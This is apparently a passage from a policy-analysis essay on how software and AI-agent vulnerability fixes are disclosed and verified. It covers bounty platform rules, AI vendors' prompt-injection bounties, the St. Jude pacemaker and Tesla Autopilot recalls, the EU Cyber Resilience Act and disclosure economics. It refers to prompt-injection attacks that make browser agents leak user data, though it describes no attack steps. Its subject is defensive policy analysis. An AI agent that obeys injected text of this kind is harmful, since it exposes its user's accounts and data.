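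That should leave analysts more time for real flaws. But a report of a bypass looks a lot like the report of the original flaw, with the same product, the same harm and perhaps one changed line. An automated check could easily mark it as a duplicate, so a person should review any report of a claimed bypass.

### Who may publish a closed report

Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, updated on July 27, 2026, a report closed as resolved becomes public within 30 days of a request if nobody objects. A report closed with any other label stays private unless both sides agree to publish it. Vendors can also require their approval before any report is published, or prohibit publication entirely.

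A finder whose report was closed as informative, as Manifold's second one was, therefore needs the vendor's permission to tell users about a flaw that the vendor doesn't plan to fix. The vendor has said that the report requires no action, and if that is true, publishing the flaw should do little harm. This weakens any argument by the vendor that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

Until July, the 2019 version of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* let a finder publish as a last resort if the vendor had been "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline for 180 days. Now a finder can do so only if the vendor has ignored a formal request for 180 days, despite reminders at least every 30 days, and the program's own policy doesn't forbid publication. A vendor can therefore keep a report private indefinitely by answering "no" to the request.

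Even the broader rule didn't always protect finders. In 2021 John Jackson published a flaw in Ford's systems that he said Ford had fixed more than six months earlier. According to TechTarget, Ford had ignored his requests to disclose it. Jackson said HackerOne banned him from Ford's program in violation of its own 180-day policy.

An anonymous researcher, binreaper, compared five large platforms in March 2026 and concluded in *The Disclosure Gap* that only HackerOne gave finders any right to publish without the vendor's consent. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* make every report confidential, including duplicates and reports marked not applicable, unless the vendor's program says otherwise. Finders also assign their test results to Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd recommends that new public programs let finders publish after a fix, but the vendor still has to approve what they publish.

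The CVE Program takes nearly the opposite approach to requests for identifiers. Its rule 3.2.4.2 requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish the record. According to the program, a vendor that offers only a restricted route loses its right of first refusal, and the finder can go to another CNA.

This rule could affect Anthropic, which closed its separate vulnerability disclosure program in May 2026 and told finders to use its HackerOne bounty program instead (Anthropic, 2026). It became a CNA that July. Anthropic would lose the first say over identifiers for its own flaws if finders could request them only through the bounty program and the program's terms let Anthropic block publication. A separate contact address without those terms would satisfy the rule.

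The rule protects the CVE record, but it doesn't release a finder from confidentiality terms they have already accepted. A finder who expects a dispute would do better to settle whether they can publish before submitting to a platform, even if that means giving up the bounty.

### Which agent flaws qualify

The main AI companies pay for reports of some prompt injections against agents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft-owned GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount for reports of attacks on agents that work with code on GitHub.

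OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* has the clearest threshold. It covers prompt injections that make an agent leak its user's data or do something harmful at least 50 percent of the time. OpenAI describes the program as covering risks outside conventional security vulnerabilities, so it can pay for a prompt injection without agreeing that its product has a security vulnerability. It may also move a report to its ordinary security program.

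A threshold like this helps the people who check reports. If an attack works half the time, an analyst who tries it four times has a 94 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attack that works once in 500 tries could take days to confirm.

But the threshold is a poor test of whether a vulnerability has been fixed. Suppose an attack works 80 percent of the time and OpenAI's fix reduces that to 40 percent. An attacker who tries it ten times still has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A finder who retests the fix would have good evidence that users are still in danger, but the attack would no longer qualify for a bounty.

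Longpre and colleagues found that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its bounty program. Google sends complaints about the content a model produces to other channels. OpenAI's safety program excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, according to awesome-ai-radar's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for AI Agent Vulnerabilities*. The distinction makes sense because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot isn't necessarily attacking anyone else.

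Anthropic runs a bounty for model safety and directs ordinary security bugs elsewhere. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires finders to apply to join and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company can therefore affect what a finder may publish by deciding whether a flaw belongs to the model or to the software around it, which is often unclear for agents.

The platforms' general rules can exclude agent flaws too. Unless a vendor's policy says otherwise, HackerOne doesn't count weaknesses exploited by malicious code as vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have used that definition to reject the ClaudeBleed report, since the attack needed a malicious browser extension, but it didn't.

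### Legal protection for finders

Testing someone else's product can expose a finder to a lawsuit or a criminal complaint, so many programs include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who research in good faith and follow the rules. HackerOne offers vendors a standard version, called the Gold Standard, and has a separate statement for AI research. The AI statement is useful because testing an AI agent may involve misleading a model without breaking into anything, which an ordinary promise about hacking might not clearly cover.

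The May 2026 record of Anthropic's old disclosure program lists the program as covered by the Gold Standard but leaves the AI safe harbor entry blank. The blank entry gave finders less to rely on, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic would have sued anyone over AI research.

A vendor can authorize testing only on its own systems. Brave's demonstration against Comet went through Reddit and Gmail, and Perplexity, which makes Comet, could not have given permission on behalf of either. Careful finders use their own accounts, which reduces the risk but doesn't necessarily satisfy every company's terms.

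The protection also depends on following the program's rules, so a finder who retests without approval may lose it. HackerOne's 2019 guidelines suggested that finders who wanted to avoid a private program's secrecy could report directly to the vendor, but warned that the program's safe harbor might not apply if they did. The 2026 version omits that suggestion.

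## Pacemakers and Tesla's Autopilot: regulators that judge a repair

Some regulators can legally require a vendor to show how it tested a fix, which bounty platforms, Project Zero and the CVE Program can't do. In the United States, these regulators include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees car safety. The FDA had to judge the security of heart implants after the people who found flaws in them had bet against the manufacturer's shares. NHTSA had to examine whether a software update had made two million Teslas safer.

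### Betting against St. Jude Medical

St. Jude Medical made pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that communicates with the implant by radio. In 2016 the security firm MedSec examined heart devices from the major manufacturers and concluded that St. Jude's were badly protected. MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specializes in short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). According to Cardiovascular Business, MedSec had a short position too. Under coordinated disclosure, MedSec would have told St. Jude first.

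On August 25, the two firms published their claims that the devices lacked encryption and authentication and that a hacker could therefore compromise a patient's implant. The Muddy Waters report, which Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, also included a statement from Hemal Nayak, a heart specialist at the University of Chicago. Nayak was advising patients to unplug their transmitters and would not implant St. Jude's devices until the company had fixed the problems. The report disclosed that Nayak was MedSec's medical adviser and sat on its board.

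St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day. Abbott Laboratories had agreed in April to buy the company for about $25 billion, and Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, said he wanted to break up the deal.

St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" the next day (Newmarker, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*, 2016). On September 7 it sued both firms, alleging that they had deliberately spread false information to lower its share price (Reuters, *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*, 2016).

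### Two outside reviews

Outside experts soon seemed to contradict each other. University of Michigan researchers found that the Muddy Waters report was flawed and had not proved that the vulnerabilities existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). In October, Carl Livitt of Bishop Fox, a security company working for the defendants, wrote that the defendants' statements about St. Jude's security were "by and large, accurate" (Lincoln Daily News).

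Both reviews could be right. The Michigan researchers criticized the evidence Muddy Waters published, and a flaw can be real even if it was poorly demonstrated. But patients had no good way to choose between the reviews, and Bishop Fox's client had a financial stake in the outcome.

The lawsuit also kept some useful evidence from the public. The cryptographer Matthew Green was on a team that independently validated MedSec's findings in Miami that fall. In *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, Green said he had never had a chance to write about the work, partly because of the legal dispute. By the time he wrote this, the FDA had already issued its recall.

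### The FDA confirms the flaw, and MedSec disputes the fix

On January 9, 2017, the FDA announced that it had reviewed the evidence and confirmed vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home transmitter (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). St. Jude released a patch the same day. A companion government notice, now published as CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory*, credits MedSec with finding a flaw that let an attacker get between the transmitter and the system it communicated with. St. Jude had validated the flaw even though it was suing MedSec.

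According to the notice, an outside security firm had verified that the patch worked. The notice doesn't name the firm. SquareX also didn't name the researchers who it said had reproduced its attack on Comet, but in this case a government agency was vouching for the account.

Nayak and MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, wrote that the fix was only partial and left serious vulnerabilities that could let an attacker send unauthorized commands, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists. An FDA spokesperson replied that St. Jude's work on the remaining flaws was "consistent" with agency guidance. The agency said the patch reduced the risk of attack, and that the health benefits of using the device outweighed the remaining risk.

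The FDA also told patients to keep the transmitter connected (Healio, 2017), the opposite of Nayak's advice, and promised to keep assessing new information. I think this was a more useful answer than "fixed" or "not fixed", because patients learned that the flaw was real, that the repair had helped, and what to do in the meantime.

The agency still had objections after its January notice. In an April warning letter to Abbott, which now owned St. Jude, it alleged that the company had failed to fix the transmitter's security and had not properly investigated battery problems in its defibrillators, according to JD Supra's summary.

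On August 29, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers, according to BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017). After the update, any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker had to prove that it was authorized. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reports that the FDA had approved the update. The update came more than a year after the Muddy Waters report and didn't cover the company's defibrillators.

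### Which claims held up

MedSec was right about the flaw in the transmitter, which both the FDA and St. Jude confirmed, and right that the January patch left important work undone. Its claim about missing authentication also held up in substance. The FDA said publicly that the new check addressed a vulnerability, whereas a silent update proved little in Perplexity's dispute with SquareX.

The Michigan researchers' criticism of the published evidence is compatible with all of this. The advice to unplug the transmitters held up worst. It depended on weighing a possible attack against the loss of medical monitoring, and the FDA, which had no financial stake in the company's share price, judged that the monitoring mattered more.

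### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla did enough to ensure that drivers did. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars to install new safeguards (Reuters, *Tesla recalling 2 million US vehicles over Autopilot safeguards*, 2023). The remedy was a software update, so owners didn't have to bring their cars in.

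Tesla made the alerts larger on some models, tightened its checks on drivers' attention, and began suspending drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the lever instead of two. Drivers had sometimes switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. With the new option, both would switch off together.

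NHTSA kept its investigation open to see how well the changes worked, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla recalls 2 million cars to fix autopilot safety flaws* (2023). It closed that investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. At the same time, it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect.

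NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons for the new inquiry, and the agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), gives the details. Twenty cars had crashed with the update installed. Nine hit something or someone in their path, six lost grip on a slippery road, and five crashed after the driver accidentally overrode the steering. NHTSA had studied the same three kinds of crash before the recall.

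NHTSA's engineers also tested the update. With the camera that watches the driver covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after it. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road that received the update, and a driver could change the setting while the car was moving. Owners who left the option off didn't get that part of the fix, like 1Password customers who kept the default settings.

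### What twenty crashes can show

Twenty crashes can't prove the remedy failed. Some drivers will crash even with very good safeguards, and two million cars cover many miles. Suppose cars without the update crashed once every five million miles on Autopilot, and cars with it once every ten million. The update would have halved the risk, but some updated cars would still crash.

NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. The letter contains 17 numbered requests, many of them with long lists of parts. Tesla had to provide:

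- the software version of every car, and the date the car received the update
- the time between the last warning and the impact in each crash, with any logs and video
- every relevant change since July 2023, and any planned for the next 120 days
- its internal messages and test results, including any estimate of how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent

No finder in the browser disputes could have demanded such a list of changes. A similar list from Perplexity might have explained why Brave's attack failed on August 13 and a related one worked later that month. NHTSA needed the list because Tesla also kept changing its software. Tesla had already adjusted one of the remedy's attention checks, and had separately released updates to reduce two kinds of crash that NHTSA had raised before the recall. The agency asked why those updates weren't part of the recall.

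Tesla had until July 1, 2024, eight weeks after the letter, to respond. If it failed to answer fully, NHTSA could seek fines of up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a limit of about $136 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would have to last nearly 14 years to reach that limit, so the fine alone might not deter a company of Tesla's size. NHTSA can also ask a court to order compliance.

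### Why there is still no answer

The inquiry appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. CBT News still listed Autopilot among NHTSA's investigations in October 2025, and NHTSA has announced no finding since. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure only measures how many cars received the remedy, so it could be just as high if the fix were incomplete.

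Part of the delay comes from relying on the company for data. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes months late, though the rules usually required reports within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In another Tesla investigation, NHTSA extended a January 2026 deadline for some crash files to March 9 because Tesla needed time to make them readable.

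The defect behind the recall was that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but neither Tesla nor NHTSA publicly set a crash rate or a level of driver attention that would count as sufficient. NHTSA asked Tesla afterwards whether it had predicted how many crashes the remedy would prevent. Similarly, a vendor that promises to make prompt injection rarer hasn't defined what counts as a fix unless it names a target attack success rate in advance.

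NHTSA does finish some of these inquiries. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely, after Tesla had improved the software's detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). When a vendor's fix works, a closed investigation helps the vendor more than its own announcement does.

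### Reopening a closed repair

NHTSA can investigate a defect again after a recall. Three of the ten newest investigations it listed in late November 2026 were recall queries. One began after five Ford pickup owners complained that their rear cameras still froze after a software repair, and Ford had reported similar failures. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA must decide whether to grant the petition. This can be slow. NHTSA took 100 days to open a review of one petition dated August 11.

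The query most similar to the disputes over AI agents concerns Waymo, whose driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after Waymo announced its updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo filed a formal recall on December 10 and stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that every affected vehicle already had the new software.

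Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can update them without waiting for customers, much as the vendor of a hosted agent can. No car was still running the old software, so Waymo could not blame that, the usual excuse when a repair seems to have failed. The complaint also came from a school district, which had nothing to sell.

NHTSA opened its recall query on November 6, 2026, eleven months after Axios reported the district's complaint. It noted that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. But NHTSA had been watching for much longer after the update than before it, and Waymo may have had more cars on the road, so here too NHTSA will need incident rates to judge the repair.

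### Europe's reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to giving regulators similar powers over AI agents. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and takes effect in stages.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives manufacturers 24 hours after learning of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available.

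The duty applies to products already on the market, as Jones Day (2026) points out, and even to those the manufacturer no longer supports. A customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting deadline running, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect that having to tell regulators may put more pressure on companies to fix flaws.

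The reporting duty probably wouldn't have helped in most of the browser disputes. It covers flaws that someone has used in a real attack and excludes routine bugs, according to TechTarget. Brave, LayerX and Manifold demonstrated what an attacker could do but didn't report any victims. Under these rules, a vendor could leave such a flaw half repaired for months without having to report it. When a report is due, the vendor itself says that a corrective measure exists.

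### Testing and ordering a repair from 2027

Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly, and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. Each EU country's market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products meet EU rules, will enforce these requirements.

Under Articles 53 and 54, these authorities can demand internal documents about how a manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. They can evaluate a product if they have reason to think it poses a significant cybersecurity risk. If it breaks the rules, they can order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it. The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets them buy and reverse-engineer product samples. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover,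 whichever is higher.

These are many of the powers NHTSA has, including the power to check whether a vendor's announced repair works. But a finder who says a repair failed can't force an authority to rule on it, and the authority may decide that the risk isn't significant enough to investigate. The authorities will also need people who can competently attack a language model. Government AI testing institutes have such people, but the institutes mostly work with the developer's cooperation.

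Prompt injection will be awkward for the authorities. The Act requires manufacturers, based on a risk assessment, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that could rule out almost any agent that reads strangers' text and can act in its user's accounts. The authorities will presumably have to accept some remaining risk, but the Act doesn't set a limit on the attack success rate.

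Products on sale before December 2027 fall under the full requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Vendors change agents so often that many agents will probably meet that condition, though a simple security patch normally wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

### Whether hosted agents are covered

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include processing on the manufacturer's servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act should therefore cover Comet and the Perplexity servers that run its agent, as well as Claude's Chrome extension and any part of its action classifier that runs on Anthropic's servers. Browsers are on the Act's list of important products, so a vendor that doesn't follow an approved standard will need an outside assessment before it sells one.

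An agent that people use only through a website probably falls outside the Act, because there is no product for the servers to support. Other EU rules on cloud services may apply to its vendor, but they deal mainly with how the company manages its own security. If a vendor offered the same flawed agent through both an app and a website, an authority might therefore be able to order a repair only because of the app.

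An authority examining the hosted part of a product that the Act does cover would have to ask the vendor for logs and a record of changes, as NHTSA asked Tesla, and the vendor may not have kept them.

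## What disclosure economics says about deadlines and rival finders

Regulators can demand a vendor's records and order a recall, but most finders can only threaten to publish. Economists have studied that threat for about twenty years. Their models mostly treat a patch as either released or not, so they need some changes before they can apply to a dispute over whether a patch works.

### Why vendors patch late

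*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The vendor pays the full cost of patching faster but bears only part of the harm that attacks do to its users, so it usually patches later than would be best for society as a whole. Attacks do more damage once a flaw is public, and the vendor wants to patch before then, so the public body can correct the delay by shortening the embargo.

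Suppose, for example, that releasing a patch on day t costs the vendor 900/t, so a patch on day 10 costs 90 and one on day 90 costs 10. Until the patch is released, attacks cause losses of 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 4 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, for example because customers leave.

On day 30, waiting one more day saves about 1 in patching costs and adds 1 in losses from attacks, so day 30 is the best patch date for society. But the vendor bears only a quarter of the added losses, so it waits until day 60, when another day would save it only 0.25. Under a 30-day deadline, each day of delay after day 30 adds 4 in attack losses. The vendor's share is 1, which cancels what it would save by waiting. It therefore patches on day 30, and the total cost of patching and attacks falls from 75 to 60.

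A shorter deadline would do harm. If the finder published on day 10, the vendor would still patch on day 30, because patching any sooner would cost the vendor more than it saved. Attackers would know about the flaw for 20 days, and the total cost would be 120.

The right deadline also depends on how much of the loss the vendor bears. If the vendor bore a tenth of it, a 30-day deadline would move the patch from about day 95 to about day 47, but the flaw would be public for 17 days before the patch, and the total cost would rise from 104 to 119. A 48-day deadline would cut the total cost to 67. Finders have no good way to measure the vendor's share. For AI agents it may be small, since a user whose email an attacker reads may never learn which product exposed it.

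*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a different game, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. That condition is more likely to hold now that a team such as Chainguard's can find flaws in PHP in one night with an AI model.

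### When a claim stops the clock

Suppose the vendor in the example can also release a partial fix on day 30. It costs 5 and blocks the finder's demonstration, but leaves attackers another way in, so users' losses continue at 1 a day. The finder hears that the flaw is fixed, treats the deadline as met and publishes nothing. The vendor then finishes the full fix on day 60, as it would have done with no deadline.

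| What happens | Patching cost | Loss from attacks | Total | Vendor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, patch on day 60 | 15 | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| 30-day deadline, complete patch on day 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 10-day deadline, complete patch on day 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 | 52.5 |
| 30-day deadline, partial fix on day 30, complete patch on day 60 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 35 |

The partial fix saves the vendor 2.5 compared with fixing the flaw properly by day 30. It also leaves society worse off than if there had been no deadline, because the vendor has spent 5 on something that protects nobody. In this example, any partial fix that costs less than 7.5 leaves the vendor better off than a proper fix by day 30.

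A retest can remove the vendor's incentive to release a partial fix. Suppose the finder repeats the attack with variants on day 30 and publishes at once if one works, and the vendor is by then too far behind to finish before day 60. Being caught then raises the vendor's cost to 57.5, so a partial fix is no longer worthwhile if the vendor expects more than about an 11 percent chance of being caught. The retest can deter incomplete fixes even if it misses most of them, as long as the finder really will publish.

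But carrying out the threat would make the details public from day 30 to day 60, raising losses from attacks from 60 to 150. A finder could avoid much of that increase by announcing that the fix had failed and withholding the details, and the vendor would still lose some customers.

Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor in their model choose the quality of its patch, and found that a longer embargo doesn't always produce a better one. They defined a better patch as one that more users install, so their finding applies only loosely to incomplete fixes. They also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, as 1Password's customers could by changing their settings. Having such users is a reason to publish sooner, but earlier publication can leave those who don't protect themselves worse off.

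### What the data show

The best-known test of whether disclosure speeds up patches is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that cataloged flaws. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. A daily chance of 2 percent, for instance, would rise to about 5 percent, cutting the average wait from 50 days to 20.

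They also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had published. Perhaps vendors take a respected public body more seriously than an unknown researcher. CERT/CC may also have chosen the most important flaws, which vendors would have responded to faster whoever published them.

Share prices are another measure of the pressure on vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a vendor lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and more when it had no patch ready. Investors could tell much more easily whether a patch existed than whether it worked, so the stock market also rewards a vendor for having a patch to announce. The estimate is nearly twenty years old, and vendors without publicly traded shares don't face this pressure.

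Competition also affects patching. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used data from 2000 to 2003 to study flaws that several vendors shared. They found that the time a vendor took to patch depended on rivals with the same flaw and on companies in other markets that shared it. Several browser agents also share a weakness, so when one vendor contains it, the others look slower.

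In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) examined 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when fewer companies shared the market, but a dominant vendor patched more slowly. Jo (2024) reached the same conclusion in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, using data from 2009 to 2018.

That is surprising, because most research on other industries links more competition to higher quality. Jo explains that browsers are free, so vendors compete on quality and earn money from users' traffic. In Jo's model, each vendor's share of the users who are willing to switch roughly equals its share of the market's total spending on security. With n equal vendors, each invests an amount proportional to √(n − 1)/n. A vendor with nine competitors therefore invests 40 percent less than a vendor with one competitor,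 because any improvement wins it a smaller share of users. A monopolist invests nothing, since its users have no other browser to switch to. Loyal users also weaken the incentive to invest, which is why dominance slows patching.

Jo's model assumes that users can see how secure each browser is. Comet's users couldn't, because they had no way to check Perplexity's statement or Brave's note. If users respond to what they hear about security, vendors have a reason to invest in influencing it.

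All four studies of patching also measure when a vendor released a patch, not whether it worked. A vendor that ships an incomplete fix in three days counts as ten times faster than one that ships a complete fix in thirty. The evidence that disclosure makes vendors act is fairly good, but it can't show that disclosure makes them fix the vulnerability completely. None of this research covers AI agents, whose vendors can change a hosted model in an afternoon.

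### What a bounty buys

A vendor can also deal with the threat of publication by offering a bounty, paying for reports and attaching conditions. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a vendor that announces its rewards before finders and attackers race to discover a severe flaw. In the model, a larger bounty makes finders search harder and win more often. If the vendor is willing to pay a bounty and both sides have some chance of winning, the program raises the vendor's profit by replacing some break-ins with payments that cost less.

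A program also gives the vendor control over publication. Without one, a finder might publish without coordinating, which costs the vendor some fraction of what a break-in would. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that participants follow the program's rules, so with a program that cost is zero. They warn that users then know less while the flaw remains open, but their calculation covers the vendor's profit and leaves out what users lose in the meantime.

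The deadline example gives a rough idea of that loss. If the finder signs away the right to publish on day 30, the vendor can go back to patching on day 60 and saves 7.5. It would pay the finder up to that amount, while society loses 15. Bounties may still be worthwhile, since the finder might never have looked without the money. But the vendor can pay for the discovery without requiring unlimited secrecy, and Gal-Or and colleagues recommend time limits on secrecy and fuller disclosure after a patch.

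In a private program, where the vendor chooses whom to invite, they calculate that it should invite fewer experts than there are attackers, or about five experts for ten attackers. If more experts split the same prize, each would put in less effort. A small group makes sense for finding flaws, but it also means that few outsiders know about the flaw when someone needs to check the repair.

Finders also respond to how vendors judge their reports. A finder who expects a 30 percent chance that the vendor will downgrade a severe flaw should value a $10,000 reward at about $7,000. Someone who has found a way around a fix should discount the reward similarly, because an analyst may mistake the new report for a duplicate of the original.

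The flood of AI-written reports has made this worse. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists how programs have responded. The platform Cantina asks finders for a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. GitHub requires a working demonstration, and the Node.js project blocks finders with no track record. In one case, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and analysts closed the reports as "informative" because they wanted more proof. GitGuardian could have provided that proof only by carrying out an attack.

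Oyama and colleagues add such obstacles to the race between finders and attackers. The obstacles discourage finders but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their main numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of expert finders from about 26 to 9. The vendor spends less on reviewing reports but suffers more break-ins, and it loses overall unless reviewing is expensive enough. Each remaining finder succeeds more often, so the platform's statistics may improve while users become less safe.

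The model's numbers are illustrative. It contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. In the model, finders and attackers also look for the same flaws. That assumption is reasonable for a bypass of a known fix, since both can start from the same patch.

### What a rival finder's word is worth

Retests cost money, and companies often fund them for competitive reasons. But the same motive gives companies that test fixes, such as Brave and Zenity, a reason to say that a fix has failed.

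Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, can measure the damage. Suppose that 40 of every 100 announced fixes are incomplete, and that a neutral tester reports about 90 percent of the incomplete fixes as unfixed, along with about 5 percent of the complete ones by mistake. That makes 36 correct warnings and 3 false ones. If this tester reports that a fix has failed, the chance that it is incomplete rises from 40 percent to 92 percent (36 out of 39).

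A biased rival looks harder and catches 95 percent of incomplete fixes, but it also calls about 40 percent of complete fixes "unfixed". If 40 of 100 fixes are incomplete, the rival gives 38 correct warnings and 24 false ones, so its warning raises the chance that a fix is incomplete only from 40 to 61 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any company in the browser disputes.

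| | Chance the fix is incomplete after "unfixed" | Chance after "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 92% | 7% |
| Biased rival | 61% | 5% |

A rival's report that a fix works is slightly more convincing than a neutral tester's, because the rival would have preferred to find a problem. Koi's confirmation of Anthropic's fix and Zenity's confirmation of Perplexity's fix therefore deserved some weight. But such a confirmation is not evidence that the fix still works if the product changes the following week.

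The rival can reach a false alarm rate of 40 percent without lying. It may call a fix incomplete because a different attack of the same kind still works, or keep trying until something succeeds. Selective publication can produce the same rate even when every tester is honest. If ten neutral testers each make a mistake on 5 percent of complete fixes, and only those who find a problem publish, readers will see at least one false warning for about 40 percent of complete fixes. A finder that publishes all its retests is more useful to readers than one that publishes only failures.

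Letting other people repeat the test removes most of the difference in reliability between the two testers. Suppose a rival says "unfixed" and publishes enough for a neutral tester to try the same thing on the same version. If the neutral tester agrees, the chance that the fix is incomplete rises from 61 to about 97 percent. If not, it falls to about 14 percent. This assumes that the two don't make the same mistake, which they might if the rival's method is flawed. The possibility of a repeat could also make the rival more careful. If fear of exposure cut its false alarms from 40 to 8 percent, its warning alone would imply an 89 percent chance that the fix is incomplete, nearly as high as a warning from the neutral tester would.

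After The Hacker News inspected Claude's Chrome extension, readers no longer needed to consider Manifold's motives when judging its claim. Nobody could independently check Brave's second finding about Comet in the same way, so Brave's motives still matter.

Users should still take rivals' findings into account. Suppose a neutral tester has time to check only one fix in five, while rivals check them all. The neutral tester would catch about 7 of the 40 incomplete fixes, and rivals would catch 38. Rivals would also raise 24 false alarms, which would hurt vendors and users, but somebody can recheck a false alarm, while an incomplete fix that nobody tests goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

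### Reputation and the vendor's own bias

Rival finders can reasonably reply that they depend on being believed. A security company that publishes every month would lose customers and press coverage if its claims kept proving false. Brave and Zenity also publicly credited Perplexity with fixes, which would be hard to explain if they cared only about embarrassing it.

But reputation discourages false claims only if people find out who was wrong. If a rival gains 10 units of benefit from the publicity around a false claim and loses 100 if caught, it still benefits on average when the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. SquareX and Perplexity contradicted each other about whether Comet asked for consent, and more than a year later neither has visibly suffered for it, because no neutral tester has published an answer. A company that publishes once to launch a product also has less to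 lose than one that publishes every month.

Platforms' reputation scores are also biased, because vendors have a large say in which reports count as valid. A finder who disputes a vendor's claim that a flaw is closed is arguing with an organization that affects their score.

Rivals may also hold back from public criticism because their own products share the weakness. If Brave told users to avoid any agent that could ever be compromised by prompt injection, it would be warning them about its own agent. Rivals therefore have more reason to hold back claims about a whole class of attack than claims about one vendor's code.

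The vendor is biased too, and probably more so, since it is judging its own work. Suppose it announces "fixed" for about 98 percent of complete fixes and 80 percent of incomplete ones. Its announcement lowers the chance that the fix is incomplete only from 40 percent to 35. When the biased rival then says "unfixed", the chance rises to 56 percent. A reader who knows only that the two companies disagree has learned very little, and could guess whether the fix is complete only slightly better than chance.

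Statements against a company's interest are much more useful. Anthropic's statement to Manifold that ClaudeBleed still lacked a complete fix settled the question for that date better than another rival's report could have, because a vendor has almost no reason to falsely say that its fix is incomplete.

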